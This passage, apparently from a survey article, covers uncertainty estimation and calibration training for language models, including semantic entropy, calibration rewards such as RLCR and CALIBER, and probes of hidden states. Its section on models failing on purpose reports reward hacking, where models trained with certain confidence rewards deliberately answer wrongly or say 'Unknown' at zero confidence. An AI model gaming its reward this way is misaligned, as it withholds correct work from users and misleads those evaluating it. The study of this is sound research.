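| 1.0 | 44.1%, 49.5% | 12.4%, 10.8% | 0.548, 0.525 |

The 68.4% that Huang and colleagues report for aligned models in general comes from Mistral alone, at one temperature. In one place they describe it as the share of errors that recur identically, and in another they treat it as the share of samples that repeat the error. At temperature 1, which the *Nature* study used, fewer errors persist, but the AUROC hardly improves.

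Self-consistency is also a weak filter for these errors. In another test, Huang and colleagues drew five samples per question and had four assistants abstain whenever fewer than 60% of the samples agreed. This removed between 1.5% and 6.3% of each assistant's confident errors. Running the assistants again without the filter removed 0.5% to 3.7%, so the filter accounted for only part of the reduction.

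### Which questions the comparison covers

Huang and colleagues also report that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 on base models and 0.51, about chance, on assistants. They don't specify which questions these figures cover, and their detailed results for assistants come only from answers with a confidence of 0.95 or more, so the figures aren't enough to conclude that alignment training makes the method useless.

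Restricting the test to confident answers makes it much harder, because the confidence score is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. At temperature 1, an answer of *T* tokens with a geometric mean of *p* recurs word for word with probability *p*ᵀ. For three tokens at 0.95, that is 0.86. The samples will therefore mostly repeat a confident answer, whether it is right or wrong. A base model would face the same problem in this range, but base models make few confident errors. If the 0.78 covers all questions and the 0.51 only confident answers, the two figures come from different tests and don't isolate the effect of alignment.

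The detailed results also contain a contradiction. For Mistral, one table gives self-consistency an AUROC of 0.535, but other figures in the same row imply that it can catch 95% of confident errors while wrongly flagging only 8.2% of right answers. Those rates require an AUROC of at least 0.95 × 0.918, or about 0.87. The row for Qwen has the same problem, so at least one figure in each row is wrong.

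The *Nature* results are better evidence about ordinary use because they cover all of a model's answers. All six models in that study were assistants, including a 7-billion-parameter Mistral, so an AUROC of 0.51 can't be true of assistants in general. Those models date from 2023, but in Goloburda and colleagues' tests, which included GPT-4.1, the best uncertainty score for questions with a single right answer also used sampled answers.

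Alignment probably makes sampling miss a larger share of errors, but doesn't make it useless. In Huang and colleagues' main comparison, confident errors made up at most 1% of each base model's errors but 5% to 16% of each assistant's. Sampling misses most of these confident errors. It may still catch many of the others, though Huang and colleagues didn't test this separately.

Within the confident range, token probabilities work better than sampling. The geometric mean of the token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.661 for Mistral and 0.723 for Qwen. Ten samples are too few to distinguish an answer that recurs 95% of the time from one that recurs 99%, but token probabilities show the difference directly.

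One experiment does suggest that the training itself affects sampling. Among confident answers, self-consistency had an AUROC of 0.508 after standard DPO and 0.658 after the capped version described earlier. But the two models don't give the same set of confident answers, so this comparison isn't exact either.

### When agreement matches accuracy

These AUROC figures don't measure whether agreement is calibrated, meaning that an answer shared by 70% of the samples is right 70% of the time. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, using four sets of questions and both base models and assistants with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. The models answered in one word, in a sentence, or after writing out step-by-step reasoning (chain-of-thought). A strong language model then reduced each sample to a short standard answer, and the share of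 samples with the most common answer served as the confidence.

Only base models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably well calibrated. Base models that reasoned first were not, and neither were assistant models, whether they answered in a word, in a sentence, or after reasoning.

The researchers' explanation starts from the loss that base models learn to minimise, the negative log-probability of the training text. Suppose that on certain questions a base model gives its favourite meaning a probability of 0.7, but that meaning is right only 60% of the time. The part of the average loss that depends on this split is

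$$-0.6\ln 0.7 - 0.4\ln 0.3 \approx 0.696.$$

If the model scaled down the probability of every wording of its most probable answer until they totalled 0.6, and scaled up all other answers so that the probabilities still summed to 1, the part of the loss that depends on this total would fall to 0.673. Training should make such an easy improvement, and once no improvement of this kind remains, the model is calibrated over meanings.

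To make the change, the model has to adjust its first token, before it has written an answer. It therefore needs some internal estimate of how likely it is to answer Regina, however the answer is worded. It could plausibly have such an estimate for a short factual answer. With chain-of-thought, the model may not be able to predict its answer until it has done the reasoning, so the theory no longer predicts calibration. The theory doesn't predict calibration for assistants either, because reinforcement learning and preference training optimise something other than this loss.

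Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated over meanings exactly when no such improvements exist. They rely on an assumption and on proofs of weaker claims to argue that training finds the easy improvements and that improvements are easy whenever the model can predict its own answer. The experiments support the theory's predictions but don't show that this mechanism produces the calibration.

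The finding on assistants is compatible with the *Nature* results, because agreement can be too high overall and still indicate which answers to check first. The miscalibration also isn't always large. In Jin and colleagues' test on trivia questions, agreement among samples had an average calibration error below 0.1 even before correction.

Evidence on whether chain-of-thought reasoning improves calibration is mixed. In *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models*, Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues (2025) report that models using chain-of-thought tended to be better calibrated on the paper's own benchmark. The effect may depend on the model, the task and the confidence score.

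### Scoring the claims in a long answer

A biography contains many claims, some right and some wrong, so a single entropy for the whole text would be little help in finding the wrong ones. Resampling it sentence by sentence doesn't work well either, because one sample may describe the person's family where another describes their career. The samples then differ even if the model has little uncertainty about any of the facts.

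Farquhar and colleagues instead turn each claim into questions. A language model splits the text into separate claims and, for each claim, writes six questions that the claim could answer. The original model answers each question three times, in as few words as possible. The program computes the semantic entropy of these three answers together with the original claim, then averages over the six questions. For one question, the entropy is zero if all four agree, 0.56 if one differs from the other three, and 1.39 if all four differ from one another. A claim scores 0.19 if all four agree on four of the questions and one differs from the other three on each of the remaining two.

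Two adjustments were necessary. The program uses a looser rule than before for short answers, treating two as equivalent if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. Because GPT-4 often declined to answer, a question also gets the maximum uncertainty if more than half of its answers contain a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available".

The researchers tested this on GPT-4's biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. The biographies contained 150 claims, 45 of them wrong. Discrete semantic entropy separated right from wrong claims better than a version of P(True) and better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. However, when the researchers discarded more than a fifth of the claims, starting with the most doubtful, the claims that remained were slightly more accurate with P(True). Most mistakes in the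 procedure came from the generated questions, which sometimes didn't address the main point of the claim. The test shows that the approach can work, but it included only 45 errors from one model, so it gives little idea of how well the approach would do on other kinds of text.

### The cost of repeated answers

For a short question, the method in the *Nature* study needs eleven answers instead of one. Grouping ten samples takes 9 comparisons if they all mean the same thing and 45 if they all differ, and each comparison may require two entailment judgements. Long texts need far more computation. Six questions with three answers each make 18 answers per claim, or about 130 for an average biography in the test, in addition to the calls that write the questions and compare the answers. A model that reasons at length before answering also has to repeat its reasoning for every sample.

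Using fewer samples saves money but makes the estimate less precise. If a meaning's true probability is 60%, an estimate from ten samples has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, and halving that error takes 40 samples. Less likely meanings are easy to miss, since one with a probability of 5% fails to appear in ten samples about 60% of the time. The expense of repeated sampling is one reason researchers also try to estimate uncertainty from a model's hidden states in a single pass.

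## Rewarding accurate confidence during training

Asking an assistant for its confidence takes much less computation than sampling ten answers, but the confidence it states is usually too high. Training may be partly responsible, because common scoring rules don't reward expressing uncertainty. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument about benchmarks. Other researchers have changed the training reward so that a model gets the most reward by stating its true chance of being right.

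### Why guessing pays

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* points on average, so guessing is better than declining however small *p* is. Even a random guess at a stranger's birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

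They also checked ten widely used benchmarks. Nine score answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade answers on a ten-point scale, but its rubric may place "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a false statement.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. If a wrong answer costs *k* points, answering beats declining when

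$$p - (1-p)\,k > 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{k}{1+k}.$$

To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of *t*, one sets *k*/(1 + *k*) equal to *t*, which gives

$$k = \frac{t}{1-t}.$$

The penalty is 1 point for *t* = 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 (the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 points for 0.9. If a model has a 30% chance of being right on each of 40 questions, guessing on all of them gains an average of 12 points under ordinary scoring but loses an average of 72 points with a penalty of 3.

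Kalai and colleagues want established benchmarks to state the confidence threshold for answering in each question's instructions. If the penalty for wrong answers is hidden, a harsh penalty favors cautious models and a mild one favors bold models. If the model knows the threshold, one model can do best at every setting. An evaluator can then vary the threshold and check whether the model declines at the right times, without asking it to give its confidence as a number. Kalai and colleagues use the term "behavioral calibration" for declining at the right times across thresholds.

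Their argument shows which behavior earns the highest score, but it doesn't measure how much of an assistant's overconfidence comes from developers pursuing benchmark scores. A version of the paper appeared in *Nature* in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

### Errors that exist before grading

Grading can't explain every false statement, because base models make them too. Kalai and colleagues trace these errors to facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. In their simplified setting, the error rate satisfies

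$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; s - \delta - \varepsilon$$

with a probability of at least 99%. Here *s* is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number of training examples. The term ε is small when there are many training examples and many possible wrong answers.

The share *s* matters because the number of facts that appear once indicates how many don't appear at all, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. A model can't work out a missing birthday from other people's birthdays, so it spreads its probability over many dates and usually produces a wrong one.

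The term δ measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it rates as fairly likely and their total probability in the training data. Ordinary training keeps δ small because, if the totals differed, rescaling the model's probabilities would lower the loss. Nakkiran and colleagues gave much the same reason for calibration over meanings. A small δ is a weaker requirement than a low expected calibration error (ECE) because it concerns only one cut-off.

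A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, but it has a large δ because it no longer matches its training text. The bound therefore applies to base models that fit their data well and doesn't rule out an assistant that avoids errors. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a post about the paper, also argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. Whether it abstains depends on what its later training rewards.

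### Adding the Brier score to the reward

Ordinary reinforcement learning with checkable rewards gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so it encourages guessing just as the benchmarks do. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, propose an alternative called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons about the question, gives an answer, analyses its uncertainty and states a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. If the outcome *o* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

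$$R = o - (q-o)^2.$$

The subtracted term is the Brier score of that one answer. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is

$$p\bigl[1-(1-q)^2\bigr] - (1-p)\,q^2 \;=\; 2pq - q^2 \;=\; p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The last expression is highest when *q* = *p*, where it equals *p*². If the model has a 30% chance of being right, claiming 0.9 earns an average of 0.09 − 0.36 = −0.27, while claiming 0.3 earns an average of 0.09. Since *p*² grows with *p*, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

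However, RLCR gives a model less incentive to improve its answers to questions it will probably get wrong. Raising the chance of success from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.03 to the expected reward, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17. Under the ordinary reward, both improvements add 0.1.

### Why a logarithmic score fails

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. The Brier score is proper, and so is the logarithmic score, which replaces the subtracted term with a logarithm:

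$$R_{\log} = o + o\ln q + (1-o)\ln(1-q).$$

At *p* = 0.3, the honest confidence of 0.3 earns

$$0.3 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.7\ln 0.7 \approx -0.31.$$

But the model could also give an answer that is sure to be wrong and state a confidence of zero. This scores 0, because a wrong answer gets no points and a perfectly accurate confidence gets no penalty. The model therefore scores higher by answering wrongly on purpose, even though the scoring rule rewards stating an accurate confidence in any particular answer.

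Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking. With the logarithmic reward above, it pays whenever the chance of a right answer is below about 0.648. The Brier score can cause the same problem if it has too much weight. With a weight of *k*, an honest model earns

$$p - k\,p(1-p) = p\,(1-k+kp),$$

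which is negative when *p* is below 1 − 1/*k*. Doubling the Brier term makes deliberate errors worthwhile below *p* = 0.5. At RLCR's weight of 1, they never pay.

Tan and colleagues also connect these rewards to the penalties of Kalai and colleagues. Imagine that a model states a confidence *c*, an examiner draws a threshold *t* at random, and the answer counts only if *c* exceeds *t*. A right answer that counts earns 1 point and a wrong one costs *t*/(1 − *t*). If the examiner draws thresholds with density 2(1 − *t*), which favors low ones, the average scores are

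$$\int_0^c 2(1-t)\,dt = 1-(1-c)^2, \qquad -\int_0^c 2(1-t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt = -c^2.$$

These are exactly RLCR's rewards for right and wrong answers, so RLCR is equivalent to grading the model at every threshold at once, with more weight on lower thresholds.

### RLCR on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from different paragraphs. They removed none, one or both of the relevant paragraphs, which left many questions without necessary evidence. In a separate experiment, they trained the same model on 15,000 mathematics problems. They compared RLCR with ordinary reinforcement learning, and with a second model trained to predict whether the ordinarily trained model's answers were right.

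The first figure in each cell is for the kind of task used in training, and the second is an average over five or six other benchmarks.

| Training task and method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: base model | 39.7%, 53.3% | 0.53, 0.40 | 0.54, 0.54 |
| HotpotQA: ordinary reward | 63.0%, 53.9% | 0.37, 0.46 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| HotpotQA: ordinary reward and second model | 63.0%, 53.9% | 0.07, 0.24 | 0.66, 0.58 |
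| HotpotQA: RLCR | 62.1%, 56.2% | 0.03, 0.21 | 0.69, 0.68 |
| Mathematics: base model | 56.1%, 47.8% | 0.39, 0.45 | 0.56, 0.53 |
| Mathematics: ordinary reward | 72.9%, 52.5% | 0.26, 0.49 | 0.47, 0.52 |
| Mathematics: ordinary reward and second model | 72.9%, 52.5% | 0.10, 0.33 | 0.78, 0.55 |
| Mathematics: RLCR | 72.7%, 50.9% | 0.10, 0.25 | 0.67, 0.60 |

After ordinary reinforcement learning on HotpotQA, the model's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.37, equal to its error rate, which means it claimed nearly 100% confidence every time. Its ECE was still lower than the base model's because it got more answers right. Damani and colleagues' claim that ordinary reinforcement learning harms calibration therefore holds only for the other benchmarks.

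RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one point. Its confidence scores were less impressive at separating right answers from wrong ones, with a Brier score of 0.21 compared with 0.235 for giving every answer a confidence of 62.1%. On mathematics, the second model separated right answers from wrong ones better than RLCR did, but it did not do so on unfamiliar tasks, and it requires running two large models. An ECE of 0.21 to 0.25 on unfamiliar tasks is still high.

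Most of the improvement comes from the reward, and asking the model to analyse its uncertainty adds a little more. Damani and colleagues tested this by adding the analysis to the ordinary model and removing it from the RLCR model. On HotpotQA, the analysis lowered the ordinary model's ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. Without the analysis, the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 and used 113 tokens per response instead of 249.

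Weighting each sampled answer's vote by the trained model's stated confidence in it also gave higher accuracy than a plain majority vote. But the confidences weren't fully consistent with each other. Only one of several competing answers can be right, so their confidences should add up to at most 1. Their sum was about 1 on HotpotQA but often higher on unfamiliar benchmarks.

### Models that learn to fail on purpose

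Damani and colleagues warned about the logarithmic reward on theoretical grounds, and Tan and colleagues tested whether models learn to exploit it. They trained the 3-billion-parameter assistant version of Qwen2.5 with different rewards and measured its accuracy on easy, medium and hard questions.

| Reward | HotpotQA, paragraphs removed | DeepMath | BigMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7%, 42.5%, 21.0% | 53.1%, 39.4%, 41.9% | 95.4%, 75.5%, 32.3% |
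| Correctness and Brier (RLCR) | 63.2%, 41.8%, 20.3% | 51.1%, 38.0%, 39.8% | 95.3%, 74.8%, 31.2% |
| Correctness and doubled Brier | 53.0%, 23.2%, 9.6% | 0%, 0%, 0% | 95.3%, 75.2%, 31.9% |
| Correctness and logarithm | 20.2%, 6.2%, 2.0% | 0%, 0%, 0% | 93.9%, 69.8%, 27.5% |

With the doubled Brier term, the model lost 16% of its accuracy on the easy HotpotQA questions and 54% on the hard ones. This fits the theory that failing on purpose increases the reward only when success is unlikely. On DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, both unsafe rewards led the model to give up entirely, and some of its responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Rewards that scored only confidence, with no point for a right answer, reduced accuracy to nearly zero on every dataset.

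The theory doesn't predict when a model will learn to give wrong answers on purpose. On the hard BigMath problems, the model was right less than a third of the time, so giving up should have increased its expected reward on many of them under the doubled Brier reward, yet accuracy hardly changed. A safe reward doesn't guarantee good accuracy either. Drawing the examiner's thresholds evenly between 0 and 1 produces a reward under which deliberate errors never increase the expected reward, but accuracy on easy DeepMath questions still fell to 33.1%. Tan and colleagues overlook this case when they describe accuracy as largely similar under safe rewards and the ordinary reward.

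A logarithmic score is usable if it has a small weight and the model can't state extreme confidences. With a weight of about 0.19, the model can't increase its reward by deliberately answering wrongly, as long as its stated confidences stay between 1/203 and 202/203. When Tan and colleagues trained the model with this weight, its accuracy on all the datasets stayed close to what the ordinary reward produced.

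The choice of reward also affects whether the remaining errors tend toward overconfidence or underconfidence. The Brier score penalizes a confidence that is 0.2 too high as much as one that is 0.2 too low. Tan and colleagues designed other safe rewards that penalize one mistake more than the other, and the trained models mostly shifted in the expected direction. A developer who cares more about false reassurance than needless doubt could use such a reward.

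### Betting on an answer already given

Another way to prevent deliberate errors is to fix the answers first and train only the confidence. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025), by Stangel, Bani-Harouni and colleagues, uses a logarithmic reward. High confidence raises the reward if the answer is right and lowers it much more if the answer is wrong. If an answer has a 0.3 probability of being right, claiming 0.9 confidence gives an expected reward of 0.3 ln 0.9 + 0.7 ln 0.1, or about −1.64, while claiming 0.3 gives about −0.61. The researchers clip the score so that a single confident error can't produce an unlimited loss.

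Damani and colleagues point out that this reward gives no credit for a right answer, so a model that can change its answers may learn to give wrong ones with zero confidence. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, avoided this problem by first training Qwen3-8B with the ordinary reward, then using the betting reward to adjust only its confidence.

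Averaged over eight mathematics benchmarks, the betting reward gave a higher (worse) ECE than RLCR, at 0.169 compared with 0.145. Over eight general benchmarks that differed from the training data, its ECE was lower, at 0.240 compared with 0.312. Accuracy was nearly the same for both, at about 65% on mathematics and 44% on the general benchmarks, so the logarithmic score did no visible harm to accuracy on questions with settled answers.

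### Confidence before and after reasoning

RLCR has the model state its confidence only after it has answered. A model that reasons at length could also estimate its chance of success from the question alone, which would help a user decide whether a long attempt is worthwhile. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trains both estimates and gives each its own target. The model attempts each question several times. Its confidence before reasoning should match the share of these attempts that succeed, while its confidence after reasoning should match whether the particular answer is right.

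Suppose a model solves a problem in 6 of 10 attempts. The target for its confidence before reasoning is 0.6 for every attempt. After reasoning, the target is 1 for the six successful attempts and 0 for the other four, because the model's solution may now help it estimate whether its answer is correct. Training rewards each confidence estimate with a Brier-style score and also rewards correct answers.

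Finlay and colleagues trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters on 30,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. The table shows results for the confidence stated after reasoning, with the smaller model first in each cell. The RLCR figures come from their own run of that method. DCPO-lite, their simplified version of an earlier method, trains a single confidence toward the average of the two targets.

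| Method | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 0.211, 0.162 | 0.502, 0.528 | 78.9%, 83.3% |
| RLCR | 0.092, 0.029 | 0.753, 0.807 | 78.6%, 82.6% |
| DCPO-lite | 0.059, 0.027 | 0.780, 0.811 | 78.9%, 81.7% |
| CALIBER | 0.028, 0.022 | 0.806, 0.797 | 78.0%, 81.7% |

CALIBER clearly improved the smaller model, but the larger one was already well calibrated with RLCR. The results for all the methods may be slightly too favorable, because the researchers used the same test problems to choose which checkpoint of each model to report. The comparison also shows the danger of relying on ECE. A method that stated confidence only before reasoning reached an ECE of 0.023 with the larger model, but its AUROC was 0.508 because it had learned to give nearly the same confidence for every question.

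CALIBER's advantage over RLCR was often larger on unfamiliar questions. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, switching from RLCR to CALIBER lowered ECE from 0.149 to 0.093 for the smaller model and from 0.130 to 0.025 for the larger one. SimpleQA, which asks about obscure facts, was much harder. Both models got only about 5% of answers right, and CALIBER's ECE was still high, at 0.296 for the smaller model and 0.399 for the larger one.

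Finlay and colleagues swapped the targets to test whether the way they were matched mattered. On the mathematics problems, the swapped version of the smaller model had a slightly lower ECE than CALIBER, 0.024 compared with 0.028. On all three unfamiliar benchmarks, CALIBER had the lower ECE at both model sizes. On TriviaQA, for example, its ECEs were 0.082 and 0.111, compared with 0.128 and 0.256 for the swapped version. The swapped version also had a different warm-up stage, which already rewarded right answers, so the targets may not explain the whole difference.

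After reasoning, the smaller model adjusted its confidence in the right direction, but only modestly. On unfamiliar benchmarks, its confidence rose by 5.0 percentage points on average when the answer was right and fell by 3.6 points when it was wrong.

### Confidences that bunch on a few values

A model can learn from rewards only about the confidence levels it states during training. Wang and colleagues sampled ten answers per question from Qwen3-8B and two other models on a set of mathematics problems. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a stated confidence below 0.5, and even wrong answers mostly had one of a few high values. Xiong and colleagues had found similar clustering in assistants from 2023.

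Reinforcement learning corrects this slowly. Suppose a model chooses between the confidence values *c*₁ to *c*_K with probabilities π₁ to π_K. If *u*ᵢ is the expected reward for stating *c*ᵢ and *J* is the average reward over all the values, the push on the raw score *z*ᵢ of that value is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J).$$

A value that the model rarely states therefore gets only a weak push, even if it would get a high reward. Suppose answers of a certain kind are right 30% of the time, and the model states a confidence of either 0.9 or 0.3. Stating 0.3 gets 0.36 more reward on average. If the model states each value half the time, the push toward 0.3 is 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.09. If it states 0.3 only 1% of the time, the push is about 0.0036, or 25 times weaker.

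After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier Math500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Wang and colleagues also report that AUROC did not improve during training, yet their average AUROC across mathematics benchmarks rose from 0.719 before training to 0.824 afterwards. Evidently, the bunching of confidence scores limited what the model learned, but it still learned to separate right answers from wrong ones.

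Their remedy, CalibSFT, prepares the model with supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning starts. The model answers each training question 50 times. The target confidence for each answer is halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's score, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 20 of the 50 answers are right, the target is 0.7 for the right ones and 0.2 for the wrong ones. The average target is 0.4, the same as the success rate.

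Many questions are so easy or so hard that all 50 answers are right or all 50 are wrong, and 61% of the confidence targets were exactly 0 or 1. Wang and colleagues therefore drew an equal number of examples for each target value. They trained the model to state the target confidence for every answer, but to imitate the reasoning only from correct answers.

The table gives results without and with this preparation.

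| Reward | ECE, mathematics | ECE, general | AUROC, mathematics | AUROC, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.145 → 0.086 | 0.312 → 0.182 | 0.824 → 0.863 | 0.694 → 0.713 |
| Betting reward | 0.169 → 0.143 | 0.240 → 0.189 | 0.811 → 0.870 | 0.699 → 0.739 |

ECE and AUROC also improved for the three other methods tested, and average accuracy rose slightly. The wider range of confidences is probably only part of the reason, because preparation also teaches the model which questions it tends to get right. On mathematics, preparation alone reduced ECE to 0.142, about as low as RLCR without preparation. On the general benchmarks, preparation alone lowered AUROC from 0.657 to 0.612, so some of the improvement still came from reinforcement learning.

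Damani and colleagues tried a short round of fine-tuning before RLCR, using 500 solutions from the base model with uncertainty analyses written by DeepSeek-R1. This reduced ECE on unfamiliar tasks from 0.25 to 0.18 but also lowered accuracy from 50.9% to 43.8%. CalibSFT caused no such drop on average, perhaps because the model imitates only its own successful reasoning. Xie and colleagues saw a similar benefit from training an assistant on its own correct solutions.

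### What developers publish

All of these experiments used models with at most 30 billion parameters. The recent model reports that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed contain no calibration figures, so it is hard to tell whether the largest assistants have learned to state accurate confidences.

Accuracy alone doesn't show how often an assistant declines to answer. Separate rates for right, wrong and withheld answers would be more informative, but they still wouldn't show whether its stated confidence is reliable. For example, two assistants could each answer 50 of 100 factual questions correctly, get 20 wrong and decline 30. One states 95% confidence in all 70 of its answers. The other states 95% confidence in 40 answers, of which 38 are right, and 40% confidence in the remaining 30, of which 12 are right. Their published rates would be identical, but users could decide which answers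 to check only from the second assistant's stated confidence.

The three rates also describe behavior under a single set of instructions. With Kalai and colleagues' penalty for a threshold of 0.5, both assistants score 50 − 20 = 30 points. With their penalty for 0.75, both score 50 − 60 = −10, worse than declining every question. An assistant told about the higher penalty might decline more often and avoid the loss, but only a test at several stated thresholds would show whether it can adjust this way.

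Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense call for every benchmark result to include a calibration score and for leaderboards to add a column for it. They want reviewers to treat a missing score as a flaw in the method, like leaving out basic training settings. Adding the score would take little work for multiple-choice questions, short answers, mathematics and code, because benchmarks already check whether each answer is right and developers would only need to record the model's confidence. For long free-form answers, researchers still have to agree on what counts as correct and which part of the text the confidence refers to.

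The proposal is compatible with penalties for wrong answers. A calibration column would show whether an assistant's confidence is accurate, and a penalty would make the main score depend on whether the assistant declines to answer when its confidence is low. The column would need to report AUROC as well as ECE.

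## Reading confidence from the model's internal states

The methods described so far derive confidence scores from a model's outputs, whether token probabilities, sampled answers or a stated number. Researchers with access to a model's weights can also examine the numbers it computes while producing those outputs. They can then change these internal values and check whether the model's behavior changes too.

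### Probes, directions and steering

A hidden state *h* typically contains several thousand numbers. To read a quantity from it, researchers choose a vector *w* of the same length, called a direction, and compute the dot product

$$w \cdot h = \sum_i w_i h_i.$$

If a hidden state had only three numbers, (2, −1, 0.5), its dot product with the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) would be 1.2 + 0 + 0.4 = 1.6. The dot product is positive when the two vectors point in broadly the same direction and negative when they point in broadly opposite directions.

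A probe is a small model trained to read confidence from a language model's hidden states. Researchers record hidden states on questions with known answers and adjust *w* until *w* · *h* separates right answers from wrong ones. They can also compute a direction *w* without training, for example by subtracting the average hidden state in one situation from the average in another.

A successful probe shows that the hidden state contains some information, but not that the model uses it. If a model is bad at chemistry, a probe could predict many of its errors just by detecting that a question is about chemistry. Steering is a more direct test. Researchers add a multiple of a direction *v* to the hidden state partway through the computation,

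$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v,$$

and let the remaining layers run as usual. If adding a "confidence" direction makes the model answer questions it would otherwise have declined, the direction affects its behavior. Whether it does so by changing the model's confidence is a separate question.

### What each stage of the computation reveals

Liang and colleagues distinguish four stages at which a method can observe uncertainty. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. Both add their results to the hidden state.

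| What a method observes | Example | What the next stage loses |
|---|---|---|
| Updates from individual heads and networks | Attention patterns | Which part contributed what |
| The hidden state | Probes and directions | The length of the vector |
| Token probabilities | Entropy of the next token | Differences of wording |
| Probabilities of meanings | Semantic entropy | – |

Liang and colleagues illustrate the differences with a half-billion-parameter model. All its samples gave the same wrong answer to the mathematics question mentioned earlier, but the hidden state still lay close to a direction associated with uncertainty. On a question of opinion, the token probabilities were spread over many phrasings, but the answers all took the same position.

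Earlier stages contain at least as much information as later ones, but the loss between the last hidden state and the token probabilities is small in principle, because the output step generally preserves everything about that state except its length as a vector. A method loses much more when it reduces the probabilities of all tokens in the vocabulary to a single number. Hidden states from middle layers can also contain information that later layers drop.

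The individual updates give the most detailed view, but Liang and colleagues consider them the hardest stage to analyze because there are so many.

### Whether confidence predicts when a model declines

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether models use their confidence to decide when to answer. They turned the SimpleQA benchmark into multiple-choice questions with one right answer and three wrong ones of decreasing similarity to it. For example, the options for the winner of an engineering award included two other people and "Golden Gate". The study used 1,000 questions, plus another 1,000 for calibration, and had four phases:

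1. The model chooses one of the four options. The researchers record the probability of its choice, corrected by temperature scaling. In a separate request, they show the model its answer and ask for a rating on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain".
2. The model gets the same questions with a fifth option, which is to decline.
3. The researchers steer one model, Gemma 3 27B, while it answers questions that include the fifth option.
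4. The instructions tell the model to decline whenever its confidence is below a given threshold, which varies from 0% to 100%.

The second phase encourages caution with a prompt warning that some questions may have no correct option, although every question has one. The table shows how the four models responded. Accuracy on answered questions is calculated from the published counts, and the last column gives the estimated confidence at which a model declines to answer half the time.

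| Model | Accuracy when it must answer | Questions declined | Accuracy on the rest | Confidence at which it declines half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 57.1% | 38% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 71.4% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 69.1% | 77% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 76.7% | 74% |

The 77% for GPT-4o is uncertain, because the published coefficients for a fit on confidence alone imply 56%. Kumaran and colleagues also tested a Llama model with 70 billion parameters but left it out of the analysis because it declined to answer only 4% of the questions. The results therefore describe models that decline fairly readily.

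Confidence from the first phase predicted which questions a model would decline in the second. For GPT-4o, a 10-point increase in confidence lowered the chance of declining by about 12 points. Confidence had about ten times the effect of any one of the other factors tested, which were the question's difficulty, the availability of relevant text on Wikipedia, and features of the question's wording.

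Even so, confidence alone had a pseudo-R² of only 0.106 for GPT-4o, where 0 means predicting no better than the average rate of declining. The other predictors had values below 0.02, so confidence was the best predictor tested, but it left most of the variation unexplained.

### Stated confidence predicts declining better than errors

Surprisingly, the ratings the models gave in words barely separated right answers from wrong ones, yet predicted declining about as well as token probabilities did. The table gives the AUROC for correctness, followed by the pseudo-R² for declining in the second phase. The regressions behind the pseudo-R² values all include the other predictors, such as question difficulty.

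| Model | AUROC: token probability, stated rating | Pseudo-R²: token probability, stated rating, both |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.631, 0.533 | 0.143, 0.175, 0.207 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.703, 0.604 | 0.121, 0.125, 0.155 |
| GPT-4o | 0.746, 0.546 | 0.153, 0.148, 0.215 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.681, 0.559 | 0.191, 0.147, 0.233 |

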